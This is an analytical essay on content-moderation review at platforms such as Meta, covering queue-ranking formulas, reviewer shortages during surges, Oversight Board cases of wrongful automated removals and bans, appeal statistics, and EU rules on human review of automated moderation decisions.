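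The new system divided each model's scores into ranges. For each range, it used recent reviews to estimate how severe the posts had turned out to be, counting permitted posts as zero. This put all the scores on one scale, which reflected both the likelihood and the severity of a violation. A post took the highest estimate from any of its models. The system then calculated what Meta called integrity value:

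integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant stops a small audience from cancelling out a severe violation. With a constant of 1,000, a post with severity 50 and 200 predicted views scores 60,000, and a post with severity 1 and 50,000 predicted views scores 51,000. Without the constant, the severe post would score 10,000 and rank below the other post, which would score 50,000.

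The system gave priority to posts whose integrity value was changing fastest, rather than simply those with the highest value, because delaying their review does the most harm. For example, a post likely to get 60,000 views in the next two hours is more urgent than one likely to get 100,000 over a month.

The system could estimate a model's accuracy only from human reviews of posts the model had flagged. It therefore raised the estimates for models with little recent evidence, so that reviewers would see some of the posts they flagged. It updated its estimates every five minutes and gave old reviews less weight. After the 2021 European football final, users posted racist comments about Black players using emoji that are harmless elsewhere. Meta quickly added a rule for those emoji in discussions of football, and the system could estimate the rule's accuracy from reviews.

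In a test in August 2021, the new ranking produced 13% more integrity value than the general model with the same number of reviewers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could have been very small. Avadhanula and colleagues estimated that the old system would have needed about 780,000 extra hours of review a year to match the new ranking. The Taliban took Kabul that month, and Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets from the test because of world events, so the test provides little evidence of how well the ranking works in a crisis.

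The integrity value formula measures only the benefit of removing violations, so an appeal over a wrongly removed cartoon would score zero. A platform that ranks appeals needs a second formula, based on how many people would have seen the post and how much its absence matters. Meta's public explanation from November 2024 lists the same three factors as in 2020 and gives no formula.

Any strict ranking can leave some posts waiting forever. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, a Facebook simulation of its review queues, tested a formula that adds a bonus for time spent waiting:

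priority = probability of escalation + α × waiting bonus

With a larger α, fewer posts miss their deadline, but urgent posts wait longer. Whole queues can also go unreviewed if their reviewers are qualified to work on a more important one. Facebook simulated reserving 40% of reviewers' assignments for a less important group of queues. Strict ranking produced more value when reviewers were scarce, but reserving assignments produced more when there were enough reviewers to get past the most urgent posts.

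### What a two-day surge does

Ranking determines which posts wait, but the length of the queue depends on the number of reviewers. Suppose 40 reviewers each handle 360 posts a day, or 14,400 in total, and 12,000 posts arrive daily. The reviewers keep up. If arrivals then double to 24,000 a day for two days, the backlog grows by 9,600 a day and reaches 19,200. When arrivals return to normal, the reviewers can spare only 2,400 reviews a day for the backlog, so it takes another eight days to clear.

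| Reviewers | Daily capacity | Backlog after the surge | Days to clear it | Longest wait, if reviewed in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 12,240 | 23,520 | 98 | 46 hours |
| 40 | 14,400 | 19,200 | 8 | 32 hours |
| 50 | 18,000 | 12,000 | 2 | 16 hours |

Without the other six reviewers, the effects of a two-day surge last for more than three months, even though 34 would look like enough on an ordinary day. When a team is already busy, a small change can make waits much longer even without a surge. In Facebook's simulation, a proposed reassignment would have increased the share of reviewers' time spent on reviews from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision from about 3 minutes to 22.

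With 40 reviewers, the 144,000 posts that arrive over the ten days wait an average of 16 hours each, or 96,000 days in total. If 60% of them are permitted, removing every post during the wait would keep permitted posts offline for a combined 57,600 days. Leaving every post up would keep violating posts online for a combined 38,400 days. Reviewing posts in a different order would change which ones wait, but would hardly change the total wait if all posts take about as long to review.

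Platforms can predict some surges. In a case about posts during Eating Disorders Awareness Week, the Oversight Board asked Meta to prepare better for periods when engagement rises and it is more likely to remove permitted posts. Platforms can also arrange extra reviewers for an election. They have less time to prepare for a war, as Meta's shortage of Arabic and Hebrew reviewers in May 2021 showed.

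### Escalating less when the queue is long

A platform that cannot add reviewers can send them fewer posts. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) model software that considers the length of the review queue when deciding whether to add a post to it. The software also provisionally keeps up or removes each new post, choosing the option with the lower expected loss. This decision stands until a reviewer corrects it.

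Let r be the expected loss per minute under the better provisional decision, and ℓ the number of minutes for which people will go on viewing the post. If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is r × ℓ. Let Q be the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The software escalates the new post if:

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

The number β determines how long a queue the software will tolerate to avoid a given loss. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1 divided by the square root of the product of the number of post types and the longest lifetime. With four types that each have an audience for 10,000 minutes, about a week, β is 1/200. If posts of one type have an expected loss of 0.4 a minute, the left side equals 20, and the software escalates a new one only while no more than 20 are waiting. For a type with an expected loss of 0.1 a minute, the limit is 5. Unlike the cost rule, which required the same expected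 loss to justify every review, this rule requires a larger one as the queue grows.

Simpler policies can do much worse than Lykouris and Weng's rule. Suppose one post arrives every minute and reviewers can handle one every two minutes. If software decides everything, reviewers who could have checked half the decisions sit idle. If every post goes to reviewers, the queue grows until they reach each post only after its audience has gone. Fixed thresholds send reviewers too many posts during a surge and too few when they have time to spare. Under these policies, the avoidable loss can grow in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stayed relevant 100 times as long, the limit on the loss would rise only about tenfold.

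The software also learns from reviewers' decisions how to judge later posts, a benefit left out of any rule based only on the current post. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which half of the texts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but people stop watching the videos much sooner than they stop reading the texts. The queue of texts stays longer, so reviewers always work on it and almost certainly never see a video. With no reviews to learn from, the software leaves every video up. The same could happen to a new kind of meme that appears during a crisis.

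One proposed solution is a separate queue for posts that the system needs to learn about. When the software is too uncertain whether a type of post should normally stay up, it adds a post of that type to the queue, and reviewers take that post next. The queue holds only one post at a time, so these reviews never take up most of the reviewers' day.

This rule did better than simpler ones in simulations, but the model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. A reviewer who misreads a satirical meme from the learning queue would teach the software to remove others like it. A platform should use its best-informed reviewers especially for that queue.

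### Two videos from the Israel–Hamas war

After Hamas led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza, violent posts surged on Meta's platforms. For posts from Israel and Gaza, Meta temporarily lowered the scores at which its software removed suspected graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. As a result, fewer violations stayed up while reviewers were scarce, but wrongful removals became more likely.

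In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike at or near Gaza City's Al-Shifa Hospital. Injured and lifeless people, including children, lay on the ground. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army, and tagged news and human rights organisations. Meta's software removed the video under a rule against showing internal organs. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal because the classifier had "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, no person was involved in either decision.

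After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the video again and could not tell whether any organs were visible. It called the video borderline and said that even visible organs would have been acceptable behind a warning, because the user was raising awareness. Meta restored the video for adults only, with a warning screen. The Board noted that Meta's software did not appear able to apply a warning when a caption condemned the violence, and that it might not have been able to send such a post to a human reviewer either. For this video, a provisional warning would have been far better than removal.

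The other video showed a woman pleading for her life as kidnappers took her away on a motorbike on 7 October. A Facebook user posted it about a week later and urged people to watch it to understand what had happened to Israel. Meta prohibited footage showing the moment a terrorist attack struck visible victims, whatever the reason for sharing it. The company had put a copy of the video in a matching bank, and its software removed the post. In *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the Oversight Board accepted this strict approach at first, because such videos could humiliate hostages and serve the kidnappers.

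Within days, however, hostages' families were sharing the footage to campaign for their release. Around 20 October, Meta began to allow it with a warning screen if users were condemning the attack, reporting on it or calling for the hostages' release. At first the exception covered only accounts in the cross-check programme, partly because Meta was unsure how many reviewers it would have. Meta extended the exception to everyone on 16 November, but only for new posts, and did not announce it until 5 December. The Board thought it reasonable to introduce the exception gradually, but found that Meta had done so too slowly. It also objected that cross-check had given selected accounts more permissive rules.

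A platform can use a matching bank to enforce a total ban with hardly any reviewers, but if it makes an exception for posts that condemn the material or report news, somebody has to read each caption. A shortage of reviewers therefore pushes a platform towards total bans, even after it has decided that an exception is right.

The Board decided both cases in December 2023 under an expedited process with a 30-day limit (The National, 2023). It overturned the original removals and approved the warning screens, but criticised Meta for also excluding the restored videos from recommendations. In a response quoted by PBS, Meta said it would take no further action because it had already restored the content, and would give no further updates because the Board had made no recommendations.

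### Lower thresholds and scarce reviewers

The two cases are weaker evidence against lower thresholds than they may seem. The hostage video came down because it matched a stored copy, not because of a lower threshold. The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the Al-Shifa removal, but the classifier was highly confident about that video, so it might have come down under the old threshold too. The appeal was the clearer failure, because software checked the same kind of evidence a second time and had little chance of correcting the mistake.

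In an invented example, a platform that normally removes posts scoring above 0.95 starts removing those above 0.80, which adds 10,000 removals a day. Of these, 1,300 are wrong if the scores in that range are well calibrated and average 0.87. But the platform calibrated its model on peacetime posts, and in a war, witnesses and journalists share graphic footage much more often for good reasons. If only 60% of the posts in that range now break the rules, 4,000 of the added removals are wrong each day.

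The change also saves less work than it appears to, because if 40% of the authors appeal, 4,000 posts a day return to the queue. The platform can avoid those reviews only by rejecting appeals automatically, which shifts the burden of the shortage to users.

Meta did not apply the usual penalties to accounts when software removed a post because it matched a banked video. Users were therefore less likely to lose their accounts over a mistake, but they still lost their posts. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not a general preference for removing graphic posts that document possible war crimes.

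A lower removal threshold is easiest to defend for material that people rarely have a good reason to share, such as attackers' own livestreams. For other graphic footage, a platform could keep the old removal threshold and put a warning on posts that score slightly below it. It could also link the change to the size of the backlog, so that normal thresholds return when the queue clears. Meta's thresholds were still lower on 11 December, more than two months after the attack. At the earlier rate, one reviewer could check a random 200 of the extra removals each day in little more than half a shift. If 40% of these removals were wrong, the sample would estimate the error rate to within about seven percentage points.

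*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) describes a system that combines several interventions and adjusts them as conditions on the platform change. In simulations of two scenarios, the system had lower overall losses than the alternatives and helped the platform recover better after a sudden shock.

Keeping thresholds unchanged does not solve the shortage either. When Israel and Iran went to war in June 2025, Meta activated its crisis protocol but left its automated systems as they were. On 15 June, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. Six users reported it nine times, but Meta's systems never prioritised it for human review. Software sent it to outside fact-checkers the same day, but they had too many posts to check and never reached it. The video received more than 700,000 views.

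Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board had selected the case, and they decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter. The Board ruled that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label, and some members wanted such labels to come with reduced distribution. Agence France-Presse had already identified a very similar video as fake. If Meta had applied that rating to close copies, it could have added a warning to the video or demoted it without waiting for review.

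Wrongful removals also continue during crises. In February 2026, two Instagram users posted videos of dead and badly injured people from Iran, where the authorities had violently suppressed protests and cut off internet access the month before. One user said the video was meant to help people searching for a relative's body. Meta removed both posts and restored them, behind warnings, only after the Oversight Board raised the cases. In *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026), the Board points out that much of the value of such posts lies in the first hours and days after the events, so restoring them later cannot fully repair the damage.

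## How can a wrong automated decision be undone?

Restoring a post undoes only part of a wrong automated decision. The same mistake may have removed copies of the post and penalised the people who shared them, and it may remove future copies. Platforms learn of many such mistakes through appeals, but most people who lose a post never appeal.

### A cartoon in the matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. It included the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

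According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta's software removed a comment containing a cartoon in January 2022, 16 months after it was posted, because it matched an image in a bank meant for criminal organisations. A reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake. Meta can set a bank to check old posts as well as new uploads, which would explain why the software removed a comment that had only three views and no user reports.

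The software also removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 (98%). The user whose case reached the Board was among the five who lost. Meta upheld that removal under a different rule, the one against violence and incitement, so people who had posted the same picture got opposite outcomes.

Meta had safeguards against this kind of error. It said two reviewers must agree before an image is added to this type of bank. The ruling does not explain how the cartoon got past that check. Meta also had an alert for banked images with many successful appeals, and the alert reached an engineering team around the time Meta removed the comment. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not removed the cartoon from the bank.

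Meta then restored the comment and the remaining copies. It also reversed the related strikes (marks against an account that can lead to penalties) and feature limits (temporary blocks on actions such as livestreaming). Meta told the Board how many posts the bank had removed but barred it from publishing the number. The 215 appeals are therefore only a minimum for the number of wrongful removals.

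### How many appeals should it take?

Several successful appeals in a row are strong evidence that a bank entry is a mistake, but one is weak evidence, because reviewers sometimes restore posts that do break the rules. Suppose 1% of the entries in a bank are mistakes. Appeals against a mistaken entry succeed 98% of the time, as in the Colombian case, and appeals against a correct entry succeed 10% of the time. Each successful appeal multiplies the odds that the entry is a mistake by 0.98/0.10, or 9.8.

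| Successful appeals in a row | Chance that the entry is a mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 99% |

These figures assume that reviewers judge each appeal independently. Even if reviewers share some habits, a platform would have good reason to suspend an entry long before the 210th successful appeal. Suspending an entry for a political cartoon during a check does little harm. For child abuse images, the platform should check the entry urgently but keep it active in the meantime.

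The Board recommended that Meta recheck banked images with high rates of appeal and successful appeal, set a time limit for the recheck and removal, and publish the error rates of its banks for each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta accepted the first recommendation in part. Some teams that run banks were using an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successes to failures is high enough. Meta expected more teams to adopt it. Staff can also move a permitted image to an "ignore" bank so that software won't remove it again.

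Meta said that each bank would keep its own standard for time limits and that it would aim to share these standards with the Board. For some established banks, teams identify within 48 hours the images that have a high rate of appeal. That would not necessarily have helped in Colombia, where the delay came after a prompt alert. A useful limit has to run until someone has made a decision and the software has stopped removing copies.

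Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that these figures alone would give an incomplete picture because a later step may correct an earlier error. But in the Colombian case, appeals reversed 210 individual removals without correcting the error in the bank that had caused them. An error rate for the bank would have counted that kind of error.

### What a full reversal includes

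The Colombian case shows how much a platform has to correct after a single mistake.

| What the platform should correct | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|
| The post | The author and readers remain without it |
| Its copies | Users who did not appeal lose their posts for good |
| Strikes and lost features | The next violation, or the next mistake, brings a harsher penalty |
| The bank entry or training label | Software removes the next copy |
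| What it has told the user | The user may go on avoiding a permitted subject |
| Similar past decisions | The same error survives in posts that are not exact copies |

A caption can change the meaning of a picture, so not every copy of a wrongly removed picture should be restored. If one user shared the cartoon to protest against police violence and another added a call to kill a named officer, only the first post should return. Under the Board's charter, Meta should likewise consider applying a ruling to identical content "with parallel context". Software can restore copies without captions immediately and send the others to a reviewer or a language model.

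A penalty can also remain after the strike that led to it is removed. Suppose a platform disables accounts at ten strikes, and one of an account's ten came from the cartoon. Without that strike the account would have nine, so the platform has to restore the account too. It can do this automatically only if it has recorded which strikes led to which penalty. If it stores only the current total, it may delete the strike and leave the account disabled.

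Removing a bank entry does not correct a classifier that has already been trained on the mistake. If a platform adds every automatic removal to the training data as a violation, one reviewer's error can produce hundreds of wrong labels. The platform then has to correct those labels, retrain the classifier and test it on similar cartoons that the rules permit.

Once several appeals reveal a pattern, the platform should look for other decisions with the same cause. It might search for near-copies of a wrongly removed image, or for posts that the same version of a model removed under the same rule. It should review the most recent removals first, since those posts may still have an audience.

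### What a platform cannot give back

On 17 October 2026, No Kings, a protest movement against US president Donald Trump, held thousands of events across the country, focused on early voting in the midterm elections. Its Instagram account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. The account returned after about 90 minutes, but the group couldn't post again until after 5 p.m. (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). By then, many of the events it would have posted about were over.

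Meta apologised that evening and blamed automated systems that react to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. A Meta spokesperson later said instead that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts at a sharply increased rate. Meta did not answer when Legum asked whether the Trump administration or its allies had been in touch about the account. The conflicting explanations make it harder for the group to know how to avoid another suspension, though they do not establish a political motive.

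In a statement three days later, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. They did not understand why the cross-check programme did not cover No Kings. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* lists advocacy groups among those the programme can protect, along with accounts at risk of wrongful removal during high-risk events.

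The co-chairs also criticised Meta for wrongly restricting advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, under its fraud rules during an election. They said Meta should have escalated the matter to expert reviewers. They warned that improper removals before an election could have an "irreversible chill" on political participation.

Ordinary posts lose their audience quickly too. If a post normally gets half of its remaining views every six hours, it loses about 94% of its views when it is taken down for its first day. A platform could recover some of these views by recommending the restored post to people who would otherwise have seen it. That might work for a cartoon or an essay, but it would do little for an invitation to a march that has already taken place.

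### Finding mistakes without an appeal

Meta has a system called high-impact false positive override that looks for wrongful removals after Meta has acted on a post, whereas cross-check works before Meta acts. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, the override finds likely mistakes before anyone has notified the company, and software then ranks them for human review.

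The four main factors in the ranking are how sensitive or topical the subject is, how likely the removal is to be a mistake, how many views the post might get, and who posted it. A reviewer who finds that a post broke no rule can restore it. Software can also restore a post that matches one reviewers have already cleared. In the Colombian cartoon case, matching led to the post's removal instead.

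One post entered the override queue but never left it. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on Facebook that the Taliban had promised to reopen schools and colleges for women and girls. Another user started to report the post but did not finish, which still triggered a classifier to check it and send it to a reviewer. The reviewer removed it as praise of a terrorist organisation. A second reviewer rejected the newspaper's appeal, although Meta's rules allowed news reporting on such groups.

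The post then entered the override queue. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) found that fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that queue, although Urdu has about 230 million speakers. The post had about 300 views and a lower priority score than others, so nobody reviewed it. Meta restored it on 25 February, five weeks after removing it, and only because the Board had chosen the case.

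By then, part of the penalty could not be undone. Meta had barred the page administrator from creating new public posts for three days and had restricted livestreaming and advertising for longer. It lifted the longer restriction and cancelled the strikes, but the three-day ban had ended weeks earlier. Being unable to publish on its main social media page may harm a newspaper more than losing one post.

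When reviewers are scarce, ranking the override queue by predicted views leaves mistakes about posts with few expected views uncorrected, as it does in the review queue for new posts. Reviewing a few randomly chosen posts from that override queue would correct some of these mistakes and show whether the software's estimates of likely mistakes are accurate.

The Board asked Meta to improve the ranking and add reviewers in all languages. Meta replied that it was testing changes in nine languages, including Urdu, and planned a central system to share reviewers among its tools for preventing mistakes. It was also considering tags that reviewers could use to record when an exception applied, such as the one for news reporting. It did not say how many more posts people would review.

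### What an overturn rate measures

Users can win half of their appeals even when fewer than half of all removals are wrong, because people who believe a platform has treated them unfairly are more likely to appeal than those who know they broke a rule. In the following invented example, software makes 10,000 removals, 1,000 of them wrong. Users appeal 40% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the correct ones. The platform either has careful reviewers decide the appeals or runs the same software again.

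| | Careful reviewers | Same software again |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 400 | 400 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 450 | 450 |
| Wrongful removals reversed | 360 | 20 |
| Correct removals reversed | 45 | 0 |
| Overturn rate | 48% | 2% |
| Wrongful removals left in place | 640 | 980 |

The true error rate is 10% in both columns. Careful reviewers have a far higher overturn rate and leave fewer mistakes in place. A low overturn rate may therefore mean that the original decisions were good or that the appeals failed to correct bad ones. Only a random audit can measure the true error rate.

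The best-known example of these figures changing is from YouTube in 2020, though the classifiers of that time were much weaker than today's models. When the pandemic emptied its review offices in March, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review and accepted that it would make more mistakes. It generally did not issue strikes for those removals unless it was highly confident of a violation. According to YouTube's figures, removals rose from about 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, and appeals from about 166,000 to 325,000. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to about 50%. In September, YouTube told the Financial Times that it was giving more of the work back to people.

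Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so the higher overturn rate probably reflects more mistakes rather than a change in how readily users appealed. YouTube reinstated roughly 160,000 videos in the second quarter, or 1.4% of its removals, but the true error rate could have been well above that because users did not appeal most of the other 11 million removals.

More recent figures from Meta suggest that appeals can miss many mistakes. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives the company's counts of wrongful removals in the third quarter of 2025 as at least 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta received 7.3 million appeals in four weeks of February 2024, a rate of about 24 million a quarter. Even if every appeal had been justified and successful, appeals at that rate would have corrected fewer than half of the 52.7 million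 mistakes. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but Meta has loosened its rules since February 2024, which has probably reduced the number of appeals.

Some users also have a reason not to contest a mistake. After a first violation of certain rules, Meta lets users either appeal or clear the strike with a short educational exercise. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* says millions of users have removed strikes this way. The exercise is a sensible offer to someone who broke a rule by accident, but a user whose post broke no rule may also take it because it is quicker, and the mistake then never appears in the appeal figures.

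In its explanation of the measure, Meta warns against reading counts of restored posts as counts of mistakes. One successful appeal can restore every copy of a post, and Meta restores some posts without any appeal. It may also restore a post because circumstances have changed, for example when a malicious link becomes safe. Meta also restores many posts in a later quarter than it removed them, so dividing one quarter's restorations by its removals gives an unreliable rate.

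European data have the same problems. The EU's public database collects platforms' reasons for restricting posts and records whether they used automation, but it was not designed to follow each case through an appeal. Researchers can therefore use it to count automated removals, but not to work out what share were wrong. Independent dispute settlement bodies reach their own verdicts, but only on complaints that users were willing to take outside the platform. These users are an even smaller and less typical group than ordinary appellants, so the bodies' overturn rates are an even poorer guide to a platform's overall accuracy.

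### Appeals against account bans

A wrongful ban takes away all of a user's posts and contacts at once. The Oversight Board published its first ruling on an account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, in June 2026. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after the user twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed that these posts were credible threats and upheld the ban, but it criticised how Meta bans accounts in general.

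More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's terms, largely from people who said that Meta had banned them wrongly or without an explanation they understood. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others had found no way to appeal, or had received a rejection within moments. The comments show what happens to some users who try to correct a wrongful ban, but not how common such bans are, because people with a grievance are the most likely to comment.

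One banned user told ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* that an appeal over alleged child exploitation failed in less than a minute. Meta reviewed the case again after a reporter contacted the company. In official statistics, a rejection like that would count as a correct decision. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI, although Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

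The Board considers an appeal ineffective if it puts the same information through the same automated process, though it does not object to using AI in appeals. It therefore wants users to be able to explain in writing why a ban is wrong, and suggests tags such as "it's satire" or "it's news reporting". It also asks platforms to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

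Users can write a useful explanation only if they know what they are accused of doing. The Board found that two of Meta's public pages contradicted each other on how many strikes could lead to a 30-day restriction on creating posts, with one listing five and the other ten. It proposed a dashboard that users could still open after losing their account, showing past violations, the role of automation and the progress of any appeal.

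The Board also found the gap between Instagram's penalties too large. Meta had restricted the banned account ten times, but each restriction only stopped it from livestreaming, and Instagram has no temporary suspension. The Board suggested a period in which users can read but not post. This would also make mistakes easier to undo, because a user who wins an appeal after a week would lose a week of posting but keep the account, its followers and its archive.

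Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations to Meta. It still lacks the authority to hear ordinary users' appeals against bans. Meta welcomed the decision and promised to review the Board's proposals, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

A second case will test how much evidence a ban needs. In February 2026 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account that had posted nothing except its profile picture, which showed leaders of a Romanian fascist movement. The account's name contained a racial slur. A human reviewer had judged the picture after two users reported the account, and its owner did not appeal. Meta itself referred the case to the Oversight Board, noting that the company sometimes bans an account because of a single element such as a name or a picture. The Board's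 *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) opened the case for public comment on 2 December.

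## When does the law require a person to decide?

The law rarely requires a person to decide before a platform removes a post. EU law mostly requires human involvement afterwards, when a user complains. Germany, however, requires a human decision before platforms block some short clips and probable parodies. UK law lets software make the decision, and US federal law has no general requirement for human review.

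Four EU laws contain the main duties. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms in general, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data. The other two are a regulation on terrorist content and a 2019 directive on copyright. The table also includes the German law that implements that directive.

| Law | When the duty applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
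| DSA, Article 17 | When the platform restricts a post | Reasons that disclose any use of automation |
| DSA, Article 20 | After the restriction, if the user complains | Qualified staff who supervise the decisions |
| DSA, Articles 15 and 42 | Afterwards, in regular reports | Published error rates and staffing |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, with exceptions | Real human involvement if the effects are serious |
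| Terrorist content regulation, Article 5 | At no fixed time, but with the aim of preventing wrongful removals | Human oversight and verification at some platforms |
| Copyright directive, Article 17(9) | After a block or removal, if the user complains | Human review |
| German copyright law | Before a block for probably lawful uses, afterwards for others | A human decision on every complaint |

### The Digital Services Act

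Article 14 of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) requires a platform to explain in its terms, before it moderates anything, how it uses algorithms and human review. The platform must also enforce those terms with proper regard for freedom of expression. But no article requires a person to approve a removal, and one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, mentions decisions made "exclusively by automated means".

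Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post or suspends an account must give the user specific reasons by the date the restriction begins. It must say whether software detected the post and what part automation played in the decision. Under Article 16, the platform must also tell people who report a post as illegal whether software handled their report.

From this disclosure, users learn that software was involved, but little about the quality of any human review. If the platform had removed the Argentine protest poem in Europe, it could have truthfully reported that software flagged it and a person decided to remove it, without having to disclose that the reviewer saw only one of the eight images.

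Article 20 applies after the moderation decision. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and so do people whose reports the platform rejected. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely on automated means alone. Most small companies are exempt.

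Under Article 15, platforms must report at least once a year on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must report every six months and break down by official EU language both the accuracy figures and their moderation staff, including those who handle complaints.

The DSA itself doesn't define an error rate, so a platform could count only successful appeals and leave out mistakes that nobody contested. Figures for each language are still useful. If a platform reports a much higher error rate in Maltese than in German and employs hardly any Maltese speakers, a regulator has reason to ask about its Maltese staffing.

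### What supervision means when a model drafts the verdict

The DSA does not say plainly whether a platform that uses a language model to draft a verdict on every complaint must have a person check each draft before sending it. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that it does not have to, because supervision can mean overseeing a process and the relevant recital says that complaint "systems", rather than individual complaints, must be subject to human review.

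Under one proposal, policy experts would examine representative samples of decisions and correct the faults they find in the software. Reviewers would need to understand what triggered a decision so that their corrections could improve later ones. People who could lose a whole account would get a more thorough review and, in most cases, could communicate with a human representative.

The wording of Article 20 also supports a stricter reading. It says that "decisions" must not rest solely on automated means. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. If a model's rejection goes straight to the user, that decision seems to rest on automated means alone, even if experts have checked a sample of others. But "supervision" would be an odd word for a rule that a person must decide every complaint.

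The choice matters to users with a valid complaint. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 complaints a day and its model wrongly rejects 5,000 of them. Experts who check a random sample of 3,000 complaints will find about 150 of the mistakes. They may recognise a pattern and fix the model, but the other 4,850 users will still have the wrong answer unless the platform reopens similar cases.

An appeal system that runs the same classifier again, with no qualified staff checking how well it works, would fail on either reading. A platform would be more likely to comply if a model closed the clear complaints under regular audit and a qualified person decided the borderline ones and the account bans. That person would need the whole post, enough time to read it and the power to reject the draft decision. This arrangement could still fail if a court adopted the strict reading, because no person would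 decide the clear complaints.

No regulator or EU court appears to have settled the question. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, made commitments from Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to simplify how users report illegal posts and challenge decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

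Easier access is useful, but it doesn't determine who reads the complaint. Meta avoided a possible fine by making these commitments. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that wrongful account suspensions remain a problem.

Two cases against X, formerly Twitter, also leave open the question of when a person must decide. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, opened an investigation under Article 20 in November 2025. It covers whether people can appeal when X refuses to remove a post they reported, whether X tells them the outcome and their rights, and whether the complaint system is easy to use. The European Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned blue checkmarks, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European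 Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

### Serious automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, so a person may have to be involved before such a decision takes effect. Losing an account that a business depends on would probably count as such an effect. Removing one rude comment is less likely to count, although some lawyers argue that any removal has a legal effect because it enforces the contract between the user and the platform.

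The prohibition has three exceptions. A platform may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the user has explicitly consented, or if a law allows it and contains suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the user must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. One interpretation is that the DSA falls under the third exception and that its complaint system is the safeguard. The GDPR would then allow platforms to remove content automatically and involve a person only after a complaint.

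In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to a moderation decision. X had automatically restricted a user's account, making it harder to find.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA, whose software scores how likely people are to repay a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same logic, a model's draft verdict might count as an automated decision if reviewers almost always adopt it. The comparison is uncertain, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies and the case did not involve moderation.

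European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. A moderator who must miss a quota to reject the model's draft has that authority formally but would find it hard to use.

### Terrorist content

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) comes closer to requiring human review before removal, but only for some platforms. Once a national authority finds that a platform is exposed to terrorist content, for example because it has received at least two final removal orders in 12 months, the platform must take measures against such content. It can choose which measures to take and does not have to use automated tools.

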